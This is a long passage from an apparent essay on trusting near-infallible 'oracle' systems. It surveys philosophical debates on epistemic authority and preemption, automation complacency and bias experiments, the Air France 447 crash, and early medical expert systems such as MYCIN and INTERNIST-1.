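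### Whether the source has already counted your evidence

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, two philosophers from Cologne, defend a narrower kind of preemption with a different argument. Their workshop abstract, *Epistemic Authority*, says that an authority's belief gives a layperson reason to think that somebody better has already evaluated the layperson's own evidence. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* gives the example of Sara, a pupil who learns that Einstein rejected the everyday idea of simultaneity. Einstein knew about the everyday experiences that make his claim seem wrong to her. If she weighs those experiences against his judgement, she counts them twice, and her conclusion will move away from that of someone who weighed them properly.

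Grundmann attaches three conditions. Sara must have no reason to believe that she has relevant evidence Einstein lacked, that his judgement rests on anything outside his field, or that the same evidence could rationally support different conclusions.

The calculations above don't meet the first condition, because they assume that your errors and the source's are independent. They apply to a person who has new evidence, and Sara has none. Both results can therefore be correct, and much of the dispute is about which case is more common. A mathematical question usually contains all the information needed to answer it, so an oracle that solves it has probably missed nothing that you know. But a patient who has secretly stopped taking her tablets knows something relevant to her diagnosis that the oracle may not.

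Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, retells a story by the philosopher Józef Maria Bocheński about training as a pilot. Bocheński had carefully calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, said 5,500 feet was enough and gave him another route. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor climbed into his own plane without answering. Bocheński obeyed, but he could not know whether the instructor had considered his possibly good reasons for flying higher.

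Constantin and Grundmann partially reply to such cases by saying that a question no longer belongs to the expert's domain if a layperson's method is at least as good as the expert's. An astronomer may predict that a comet will be visible to the naked eye tonight, but anyone can go outside and look. Jäger finds it odd that the astronomer would then lose her authority even if people looked up and saw the comet. The dispute seems to be mostly about the word "authority", since both sides would tell the layperson to trust their own eyes.

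Agreement is a harder case for preemption. Katherine Dormandy argues that if you have a good reason for a belief and an authority shares it, your reason and the authority's word together support the belief better than the authority's word alone. The second table supports her argument. Agreement with the 95% source raises the chance that the source is right to 0.98, while strict preemption would leave it at 0.95. A preemptionist can reply that this counts the same reason twice if the authority relied on it too. Jäger answers that learning that an expert relies on your reason is new information, because it suggests that the reason is good. That seems right, although the extra support will usually be smaller than in the table, which assumes independent errors.

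### Answers that seem absurd

Jennifer Lackey, another critic, asks what a believer in preemption should do when a trusted doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. If the doctor's word has replaced all your own reasons, you seem to have no reason left to reject the prescription. Zagzebski, who invented the case, says you can stop regarding the doctor as an authority.

Grundmann thinks this lets the replaced reasons back in. He compares them to how an object looks under a red lamp. Once you learn that the lamp is red, the object's looking red is no evidence of its colour. However vivid the red is, it also cannot show that the person who told you about the lamp was mistaken.

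The comparison works for Sara but not for the person who is right 70% of the time on independent evidence. White objects also look red under the lamp, so an object's red look is no evidence that it is red. An independent opinion that is usually right is evidence about the question, and it can also be used to check the source. Grundmann allows something similar. He says that when a person has only weak evidence that the source is an expert, the expert's word may only partly cancel the person's own reasons.

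He also allows people to reject absurd answers by consulting other experts, looking for logical mistakes, or drawing on a different discipline. If five friends share a bill of €242 and one calculates that each owes €450, the others can reject the figure without redoing the division, because no share can exceed the whole bill.

But Grundmann denies that seeming absurd is in itself a reason to reject an answer. If a rope tied tightly round the equator were made 12 metres longer and lifted evenly all the way round, it would be about 1.9 metres above the ground. Most people guess that the gap would be close to nothing. A very good oracle would give many correct answers that seem absurd, and users who rejected them would lose some of its most valuable work.

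Lackey's other main objection is that people can choose the wrong authorities. Someone raised among white supremacists may sincerely judge that the group's leaders know best, and preemption would require them to set aside their own doubts. Jäger replies that such leaders were never authorities by his definition, because they do not know more than their followers. He admits that this does not help people identify real authorities. A buyer who chose an oracle using a test with a faulty answer key would have the same problem.

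Keren's own case for preemption rests on trust. Parents who trust a babysitter see no need to hide cameras around the house. Similarly, he argues, if you trust a speaker, you do not weigh all the other evidence as a precaution. Jäger points out that trust comes in degrees, and that Keren describes what full trust involves without showing when it is rational. Users of an oracle have to decide whether to take that precaution.

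### Lange's rule for AI

Lange thinks the usual objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI system. Its limits are harder to detect than a human expert's, and it can shape what people read and believe, which makes a bad source harder to recognise. A doctor who drops her own reasons for a diagnosis in favour of an unexplained verdict gets no new reasons, so if she later discovers that the system was faulty, she has nothing left to support the diagnosis.

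He therefore wants users to weigh the AI's answer together with their own reasons, a total evidence view in line with work by Dormandy, Jäger, Lackey and Trent Dougherty. His practical rule is that users should defer except in four situations, where they should withhold or reconsider deference. The table lists these situations beside Grundmann's limits on preemption.

| Lange: withhold or reconsider deference if | Grundmann: limit on preemption |
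|---|---|
| The question lies outside the system's validated domain | The expert's word replaces your reasons only if it rests on expertise in that domain |
| Evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors | Logical mistakes and conflicts with other disciplines still count against the expert |
| A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees | The opinions of other experts still count |
| You have reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | The expert's word does not replace evidence that the expert may not have considered |

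The two lists are so similar that preemption returns as the default in Lange's view. If none of the four situations applies, the user accepts the AI's answer, and their own reasons have no further effect on which answer they accept. Lange could say that these reasons still affect how confident the user should be, as they do in the calculations above, but his rule covers only whether to believe something.

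The remaining difference is that a believer in preemption can stop thinking about a question once the authority has answered it, while Lange's user has to watch for the four situations and know enough to recognise them. Lange sees this as an advantage, since it gives a reason for human oversight that does not depend on moral or political values. He accepts that the standard is demanding and that few current systems meet it. He thinks some specialised systems for reading medical images come close, if they have been through rigorous clinical tests and doctors have a way to question odd results.

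The fourth situation is the hardest to recognise, because users of an opaque system cannot see what it has considered. Lange suggests giving it the missing information and asking again, which Bocheński could not do once his instructor had taken off. Asking again helps only if the system responds to good evidence and does not give in to anyone who objects. The philosopher Sarah Wright argues that a human expert who accepted preemption would treat their own belief as a replacement for everything other people could tell them, and so become closed-minded. An oracle that dismissed its users' information would have the same fault, however good its record.

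### Whether a machine can be an authority at all

So far we have assumed that the oracle could be an authority. On the standard view, an authority must know or understand much more about a subject than the people who consult it. Many philosophers doubt that language models have beliefs, and a model without beliefs could not know anything.

*No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) reports that the philosopher Rico Hauswald responds by revising the standard view. In his view, deferring to a language model means treating its outputs as signs of the truth that are reliable enough to base your beliefs on. People already use thermometers this way without thinking that thermometers have beliefs about the weather.

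Mizrahi rejects this for two reasons. He argues that language models are "bullshit machines", in the philosophical sense that they produce speech without concern for whether it is true, and that they cannot take responsibility for what they say. The title of Hauswald's reply, *Why Shouldn’t There be Reliable “Bullshit Machines”?*, points to the weakness of the first argument. A lack of concern for truth is a good reason to expect errors from a source with no track record, but it counts for much less against a source whose answers people have checked and found correct.

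*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) supports the second argument, holding that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief only if people accept responsibility for them. *Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Facchini and Termine, 2024) likewise rejects the idea that high accuracy makes an AI system a genuine expert that people are obliged to rely on. Responsibility matters after a wrong answer, when somebody has to explain it and put things right. But a machine that is right 99.9% of the time is still a better guide than a person who is right 70% of the time, whoever is responsible for its answers. These objections therefore do little to weaken step 3 if it is only about what to believe, and rather more to weaken any claim that people owe the machine respect.

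Keren distinguishes a government's authority from an expert's, and the difference also bears on step 4. A government can create a duty to drive on the left simply by ordering it, even if nobody had any reason to do so before, but an expert cannot create good reasons for a belief simply by asserting it. If she has no good reason for what she says, her word gives her listeners only a misleading reason to believe it.

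### True belief without understanding

Someone who takes the oracle's word for the rope has a true belief about one rope. Understanding the answer requires knowing that a circle's radius is its circumference divided by 2π, so adding 12 metres to the circumference always adds 12 ÷ 2π, or about 1.9 metres, to the radius. Anyone who knows this can give the same answer for a football or for Jupiter, and would notice if the oracle said 19 metres.

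Jäger describes understanding as a grasp of how the parts of a subject fit together, including how strongly each reason supports a conclusion. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), he contrasts a "Hobbesian" authority, whose verdict replaces your reasons, with a "Socratic" one, who helps you see how strong your reasons are. Socrates himself often claimed not to know the answer. Good teachers are usually Socratic. When a pupil makes a mistake, they want the pupil to see where the reasoning went wrong, not just copy down the right answer.

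An oracle could do some of this too if people asked it to explain its answers, which is consistent with Zagzebski's thesis. But people who will accept the verdict anyway have less reason to make the effort. For many purposes this hardly matters. A passenger needs a bridge to hold and can leave it to engineers to understand why it does. But an engineer who has only the oracle's word for the design will not know which changes are safe if the builders run out of the specified steel.

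Deferring to a source can also weaken a person's ability to check it. Lange worries that experts who always defer will gradually lose their skills. In the calculations above, a person who was right 70% of the time could use their disagreements with a source to tell whether it was perfect or flawed. If their accuracy falls to 50% from lack of practice, they will disagree with any source half the time, whether it is perfect or guessing, and can no longer use their disagreements to tell the difference.

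## What happens to people who watch a nearly faultless machine

An institution that relies on a very accurate machine usually keeps a person beside it to catch the rare mistake. Pilots watch the autopilot, and a tax office might have a clerk read an oracle's rulings before sending them out. This arrangement works only if the person can still notice a mistake and deal with it, and both get harder as the machine improves.

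### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft, is the classic account of the problem. Designers often regard human operators as unreliable and automate as much of the work as they can. This leaves the operator with the tasks they could not automate, usually including watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

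As the machine improves, it fails less often, and the people watching it have less to see. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some managers make operators write down the readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

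The operator also loses practice. When experienced operators change the output of a plant, they make a few well-judged adjustments and the output moves smoothly to the new level. Beginners overshoot and then overcorrect, so the output swings back and forth. An expert who has spent years watching a computer make these changes may have become a beginner again. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never acquire those skills.

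People who monitor a machine also lose knowledge of the current situation. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who takes over from a computer in an emergency doesn't have time to do that.

The operator has to take over in an emergency, when the usual actions may not work. This requires more skill than normal, but the operator now has less. The machine can make matters worse by hiding a fault. For example, a controller that opens a valve a little further each hour to make up for a leak will keep the pressure normal until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

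Bainbridge's most serious objection applies directly to an oracle. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, it makes little sense to have that person judge whether each decision is right. The person can only ask whether the decision looks acceptable, and Bainbridge calls the monitor's job "an impossible task". A certificate would make it possible. Without one, the monitor is like the person in the last section who is right 70% of the time and disagrees with a source that is right 99.9% of the time.

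She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

### Watching for failures in the laboratory

Researchers call it "complacency" when people monitor a machine less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment designed to produce it. In a simple computer flight simulation, twenty-four adults kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks, while an automatic routine monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. When the routine missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

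Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For some participants, the routine caught 14 of them (87.5%) in every block, and for others it caught nine (56.25%). For the rest, it alternated between the two rates from block to block. The experimenters told all the participants that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed, but also to focus on the joystick and the fuel.

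Participants whose routine varied soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. Those with a constant routine caught far fewer. The experimenters switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant group improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the other group. The two groups did equally well with the joystick and the fuel, so the participants who caught more malfunctions had not neglected their other tasks.

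*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments of this kind with 40 people. The gap between constant and variable routines appeared after about 20 minutes. People monitored the machine badly only when they had something else to do. When watching the gauges was their only task, they detected failures very well with either kind of routine, at least for half an hour.

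People with the constant 56.25% routine did no better than people with the constant 87.5% routine, although they had seven malfunctions to catch in every block instead of two. This does not fit the usual account, in which people monitor a machine less well when it is more reliable. Parasuraman and colleagues had expected constant reliability to matter, because people may form an early view of an unchanging machine and stop revising it. But they were surprised that the level of reliability made no difference. With so few people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

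In *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the gauges from the edge of the screen to the centre to test whether participants had monitored them poorly because they were looking elsewhere. Twelve non-pilots did the task, six with a routine that was constantly 87.5% reliable and six with one whose reliability varied. The constant group still monitored poorly. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that putting a warning in front of people does not ensure that they will take it in.

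These machines failed every few minutes. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had people monitor a more reliable machine, which failed only once in a half-hour session. People were more likely to miss the failure if it came late in the session or if they had other tasks.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined the results of 18 experiments. As automation took over more of a task, people performed better and had less work while it functioned properly, but when it failed they performed worse and knew less about what was going on. The losses were greatest when automation moved from analysing information to selecting the action. An oracle can do either, depending on whether people ask it "Is this tank leaking?" or "Which valve should I close?"

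### Following the machine against the gauges

People can also make mistakes by following a machine's advice, or by failing to act without its prompt, despite contrary evidence available to them. This is called automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested for both kinds of mistake in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Participants in a simulated flight had to respond to events shown on their gauges. Some also had a computer that announced the events and recommended what to do. Participants knew that the gauges were always right and that the computer was very reliable but not perfect.

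When the computer failed to announce an event, the people using it responded 59% of the time, while people with only the gauges responded to the same events 97% of the time. Psychologists call missing an event in this way an error of omission. An error of commission is doing something wrong because a machine recommended it. When the computer recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, participants followed it about 65% of the time.

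The 97% and 59% cover only events that the computer missed, so they do not show which group would do better on a long flight where it missed very few. They do show that people with a good machine are much less likely to notice the problems it misses than people without one. A safety engineer who used the detection rate of unaided people to predict how often people would catch the machine's mistakes would be far too optimistic.

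### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

Part of the problem is that people often miss things that rarely appear, even when no machine is involved. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only one display in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people also decided much more quickly that a display had none.

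A clerk checking an oracle's answers for mistakes is also searching for something rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect occurs in trained airport screeners and radiologists, and that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards become rare. Expertise and high stakes evidently do not remove the effect.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many of the misses to haste. People get used to answering "no" and sometimes do so before they can stop themselves, but they catch many of these mistakes when they can correct their last answer. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people looking for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed most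 of the misses to wandering attention. Both explanations could apply to a bored clerk.

The effect has proved hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and other colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only one increased detection, and it also led to more false alarms. It inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right.

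### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the last minutes from the flight recorders in its 2012 final report.

The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet on autopilot. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed on one display dropped within moments from 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.

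One of the co-pilots took the controls at once and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning sounded for 54 seconds. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, but he mostly kept pulling it up, and neither co-pilot mentioned the warning. By the time the captain returned, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

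Much of this fits Bainbridge's account of taking over from automation. The co-pilots got control near the aircraft's maximum altitude, at night, in some turbulence and without a reliable speed reading. Within a minute the aircraft was outside its safe flying range. The co-pilot at the controls had flown 61 hours in the previous 30 days, but with only two take-offs and one landing, and on long flights the autopilot does nearly all the flying in between. BEA thought a better understanding of how aircraft behave at high altitude could have helped the pilots considerably. It also noted that a pilot is unlikely to come close to a stall more than a few times in a career.

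Automation may also have misled the co-pilot. The flight director, which shows pilots where to point the nose, disappeared from the display and then came back. When the stall warning began, the flight director was indicating that he should raise the nose slightly. The BEA thought this probably influenced him and made the warning less believable. The procedure for unreliable airspeed calls for switching the flight director off, but the crew left it on.

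He may also have shared a common belief that this type of aircraft could not stall, which was nearly true while the normal flight controls were working. If he did, he was applying it in conditions where it no longer held, and the change in conditions appeared in the cockpit as one message among many.

Other causes had little to do with reliance on automation. The speed probes iced up. In the 46 seconds before the long stall warning, a different alarm sounded for 34 seconds and probably made it harder to think. The co-pilots did not tell each other clearly what they were trying to do. BEA's *Accident on 1st June 2009 to the Airbus A330-203* (2012), a presentation of the findings, lists the crew's failure to connect the lost airspeed with the procedure for it. They had practised that procedure in a simulator within the previous year.

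The stall warning was confusing. Deep in the stall, the aircraft's speed readings became invalid and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to bring the problem back. Crews in earlier incidents had also doubted stall warnings, according to the BEA.

The accident is therefore good evidence that people can be unready to take over from a machine when they rarely have to. It does little to show that they become complacent about monitoring it, because the crew noticed the disconnection immediately. A single crash also cannot show how often such handovers go wrong, or whether pilots with more practice at flying by hand would have saved this aircraft.

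### When it makes sense to watch less

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that missing a failure does not prove that a person was complacent. Someone with several things to watch has to divide their attention, and should look least often at the one that fails least often. Even a person who did this perfectly would miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out how often people ought to look and find that they look less often.

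Whether checking an oracle's answers is worth the time depends on the stakes. Suppose checking an answer takes ten minutes and catches 70% of mistakes. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, a checker will spend about 240 hours for each mistake found. If one in 100,000 is wrong, this rises to about 24,000 hours, or some twelve years of full-time work. That much checking might be reasonable for the dose of a dangerous drug, but it would be absurd for restaurant bookings.

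This defence works less well for the flight simulation. Participants with the constant routine could say that they had followed the instruction to focus on the joystick and the fuel, but they did no better at those tasks than the people who also caught most of the failures. Watching the gauges less may still have been sensible if watching them was tiring, which the scores would not show.

A stronger reply to Bainbridge is that automation can improve safety even if it makes people worse monitors. This table uses invented figures for a person who never rejects a right answer.

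| How often the machine is wrong | Share of its mistakes that the person catches | Mistakes that get through per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 80% | 2,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 80 |

The results improve steadily even though the person monitoring the machine gets steadily worse at catching errors. Anyone choosing between the first machine with an alert monitor and the last with an inattentive one should therefore take the last. But assuming that the monitor still catches 80% of errors would wrongly put the final number of missed errors at 20 instead of 80.

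Aviation seems to have followed this pattern. The rate of fatal accidents on commercial jets fell by well over 90% between the 1960s and the 2010s, while cockpits became far more automated. Engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and training also improved, so automation doesn't account for the whole decline. A critic who cites Air France 447 also has to count the accidents that automation prevented, even though they don't appear in accident records.

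In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that excessive trust, the usual explanation for why people follow machines when they should not, is only part of the reason. In one of the studies, trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in how much people relied on the machine. Professional experience generally offered some protection, and people made better decisions when they put more effort into checking. People who saw the machine's suggestion before forming their own view were more likely to accept it when it was wrong.

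Three of the studies found no automation bias. In one, participants decided whether to end teachers' contracts. They were more likely to follow a low score from the algorithm when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than a Dutch-sounding one. They were using the machine selectively, to support what they already believed. A person who does this will sometimes fail to correct the machine's mistakes and sometimes reject its right answers, so urging them to trust it less would not help much.

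### From 87.5% to almost always right

The best-known experiments used a machine that missed one malfunction in eight. Systems that might deserve to be called oracles are far more reliable, so we cannot assume the laboratory results apply to them. At the pace of the flight simulation, a routine that caught 99.99% of malfunctions would miss one about every 104 hours. The 40 participants in the 1993 experiments spent a combined 80 hours at the task, so on average they would have seen less than one failure among them.

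Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could still limit people's performance after a machine failed completely, if it had been 99% to 100% reliable until then. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Their data show no trend to extrapolate, because people monitored the routines that were 56.25% and 87.5% reliable about equally badly.

Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used data from a game in which players search luggage for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. This rarest group included 30 of the 78 kinds of illegal item. If the same holds for an oracle's mistakes, people who check its answers will miss most of the rare ones.

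But although each of those items was rare, players were finding other illegal items all the time. The result suggests that people will miss an unfamiliar kind of mistake even while they are catching familiar ones. It does not show how they would do if mistakes of every kind almost disappeared, or if lives depended on catching them.

An oracle's user usually has more time to check a doubtful answer than a cockpit crew has in an emergency, but may get less warning that something is wrong. Someone who doubts an oracle's answer about a tax bill can usually spend an afternoon looking into it, while the crew of Air France 447 had less than a minute before the aircraft left its safe range. Their autopilot did disconnect when it could no longer function, whereas an oracle may give a wrong answer in the same confident style as a right one, with no gauge to show the correct answer.

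So people will probably catch a smaller share of mistakes as an oracle improves, but there is no good basis for saying how much smaller. An employer would find it hard to measure. A clerk who reads 50 answers a day from an oracle that is wrong once in 10,000 will see about one mistake in 200 working days. Collecting 30 mistakes to estimate how often the clerk catches them would take most of a career. The employer could plant false answers to get a result sooner, but then mistakes would no longer be rare, and the clerk would probably be more alert than usual.

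## Medical expert systems and their successors

Medicine has one of the longest records of people working with machines that give advice. Doctors at first used this advice too little. In the 1970s, several programs diagnosed or prescribed about as well as specialists, but hardly anyone relied on them. After later systems entered routine practice, researchers began to find doctors accepting wrong advice that they could have rejected.

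### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating serious infections. It was an expert system, a program that stores specialists' knowledge as "if–then" rules, and it worked backwards from its goal. To choose a drug, it had to identify the organism causing the infection, so it searched for rules that could do this, and then for the facts those rules needed. When no rule could supply a fact, it prompted the doctor to enter it.

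*Details of the Consultation System* prints one of these, Rule 037, in English. Under this rule, if an unidentified organism is Gram-negative (a standard dye turns it pink), rod-shaped and able to grow in air, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and +1 (certainly true). The doctor could also attach certainty factors to the facts. Suppose the laboratory is sure about the stain (1.0), fairly sure about the shape (0.9) and less sure that the organism grows in air (0.7). According to University of Texas at Austin's *Rule Certainty Factors*, the program takes the lowest of these and multiplies it by the rule's own factor:

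0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

If a second rule supports the same conclusion with a factor of 0.5, it closes half of the remaining gap to certainty:

0.56 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.78

This does not mean that MYCIN was right in 78% of such cases. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* recounts that MYCIN's designers first tried to treat the numbers as probabilities and gradually gave that up. The factors ranked the possibilities well enough to choose a treatment, but nobody could check them against how often MYCIN was right, as one can check a weather forecaster's percentages against how often it rains.

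### How the early systems scored

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a test of MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis in which the doctors had to prescribe before anyone had identified the cause. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists then marked all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

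| Prescriber | "Acceptable" marks out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most markers, out of 10 | Cases where a treatable organism was left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-marked faculty specialist | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-marked faculty specialist | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored 65%, against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists, but it beat the best of them by only two marks out of 80. Yu and colleagues' statistical test rules out that all ten prescribers were equally good, but it does not show that MYCIN was better than any particular specialist. MYCIN left no organism uncovered in the ten cases, but with so few cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

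The markers often disagreed. For one patient MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as four of the markers would have done. The other four wanted to add a second drug and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. A score of 65% from such a panel therefore reflects differences between the specialists as well as faults in the advice. The doctors who had treated the patients matched MYCIN on two of the three measures, but did so by prescribing several broad-spectrum drugs. In six of the ten cases they gave two or three drugs when one or none would have been enough.

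In Leeds, the surgeon Tim de Dombal's program diagnosed sudden abdominal pain using Bayes' theorem instead of rules. It drew on records of how often each symptom had occurred with each of a few common causes, such as appendicitis. *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal and colleagues, 1972) reports a test of the program on 304 patients as they came into hospital. It diagnosed 91.8% of them correctly, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient.

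Hospitals elsewhere did not reproduce that accuracy, perhaps because their patients and their ways of recording symptoms differed from those in Leeds. Doctors still seem to have benefited. Adams and colleagues (1986) followed 16,737 patients in eight centres and found that the accuracy of doctors' first diagnoses rose from 45.6% to 65.3% after the system was introduced. The share of patients with appendicitis whose appendix burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. The study compared results before and after, so other changes may have contributed. The doctors also had to fill in a structured form for each patient, and de Dombal's group thought that this in itself improved their diagnoses.

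INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, was designed to diagnose diseases across all of internal medicine and had profiles of over 500 of them. For each finding in a profile, one number showed how strongly the finding suggested the disease and another how often patients with the disease had it. The program gave a disease points for the observed findings that the disease explained, and took points away for expected findings that were absent and for observed ones that the disease left unexplained. It settled on a diagnosis once one disease was 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor.

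Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, tested the program on hard cases that a medical journal had published in 1969. The patients had 43 major diagnoses, and pathologists had confirmed nearly all of them. INTERNIST-1 found 25, the hospital's own doctors found 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases for the journal found 35. The program also named 11 diseases that the patients did not have, while each group of doctors named 13.

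These results cover only 19 of the 42 cases the researchers examined. They left out the other 23 because INTERNIST-1's knowledge base lacked at least one major diagnosis in each, so the program could not have got them completely right. That was a fair way to test the method, but a doctor with a puzzling patient cannot know in advance whether the knowledge base includes the disease. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for use with patients.

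### Why good scores did not bring authority

MYCIN never entered routine use, although it did at least as well as specialists in a blinded test. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, observed that few programs, if any, were then advising doctors as consultants. One reason they gave was that seemingly independent rules interacted in ways that were hard to predict, so new knowledge often interfered with old as a program grew. Rule-based systems did well at jobs like tracing faults in telephone lines, where the subject was limited and some mistakes were tolerable. In medicine they were used for a few narrow tasks, such as interpreting breathing tests. Miller (1994), in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, noted that simple diagnostic systems were common by the mid-1990s, though no single one was widely used.

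The programs were also slow to consult. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* begins by explaining to the doctor which keys delete a typing error. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) reports that an INTERNIST-1 consultation took 60 to 90 minutes. The user had to translate the patient's condition into the program's vocabulary of several thousand findings, then wait while it worked. Only people with access to a particular computer facility at Stanford could run it.

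If a patient died after a doctor followed the program's advice, nobody knew whether the doctor, the hospital or the programmers would be liable. Yu and colleagues listed the legal implications among the questions their evaluation had left open. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, mention another obstacle that others had noticed, doctors' view of such tools as a threat to their jobs and professional standing.

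Doctors also wanted programs to explain their conclusions. Schwartz and colleagues thought it unreasonable to rely on a program that could not do so, since any consultant has to justify a conclusion to the doctor responsible for the patient. MYCIN could explain itself up to a point, by showing the rule behind a question when a doctor typed WHY. INTERNIST-1 did worse. Once it had settled on a disease, it attributed every matching finding to that disease and could not go back if later evidence pointed elsewhere. In one case it attributed a patient's low potassium to brain disturbance from liver failure. Low potassium can help bring on that disturbance, so the program should have looked for a separate cause. A doctor who saw only the list of diagnoses would not have known that the low potassium still needed explaining.

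Some of these reasons are better objections to step 3 of the argument than others. Slow typing is a reason not to consult a source, but it is no reason to disbelieve the answer. The narrow domain and the missing explanation do affect whether you should believe it, because both make it harder to tell whether the answer takes the particular patient's condition into account.

### The "Greek Oracle"

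Miller and Masarie, two members of the INTERNIST-1 team, criticised their own earlier ambitions in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990). They argued that early systems failed to win doctors over partly because designers had imagined a consultation in which a baffled doctor hands over the whole case and waits passively for a verdict, like a Greek at Delphi.

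Miller later explained that the model is mistaken about doctors. Few lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard. They usually have a specific difficulty, such as a finding that does not fit or a suspicion that they have forgotten something. They also know things about the patient that never reach the program. Quick Medical Reference (QMR), his successor to INTERNIST-1, kept the earlier program's knowledge base but split the long consultation into small tools that worked in seconds or minutes.

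A doctor could enter fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, and receive a ranked list of 135 possible diagnoses, with an infection of the heart valves first. With another tool, the doctor proposed a diagnosis and QMR listed which findings it explained, which expected findings were absent, and which to look for next. Schwartz and colleagues had already noticed that a program can examine a doctor's plan far more easily than it can devise one.

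When the team demonstrated the toolkit to physicians, many expected functions that it did not have and overlooked some that it did. An hour's lecture was not enough, and they learned to use it well only by working on problems of their own with an experienced user beside them. A company began to market QMR in 1990, but sales eventually faltered, which Miller attributes to inadequate training.

Decades later, some doctors still made little use of computer advice. *Feasibility and impact of a computerised clinical decision support system* describes clinicians using a system that recommended tests for patients with new chest pain. The clinicians disagreed with its recommendations in almost half of the cases and kept to their original decision every time. In two thirds of the cases, they consulted it only after they had told the patient their decision and the patient had left the room. They may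 often have been right to disagree, but consulting the system so late left little chance of its advice changing their decisions.

### Accepting the machine's mistakes

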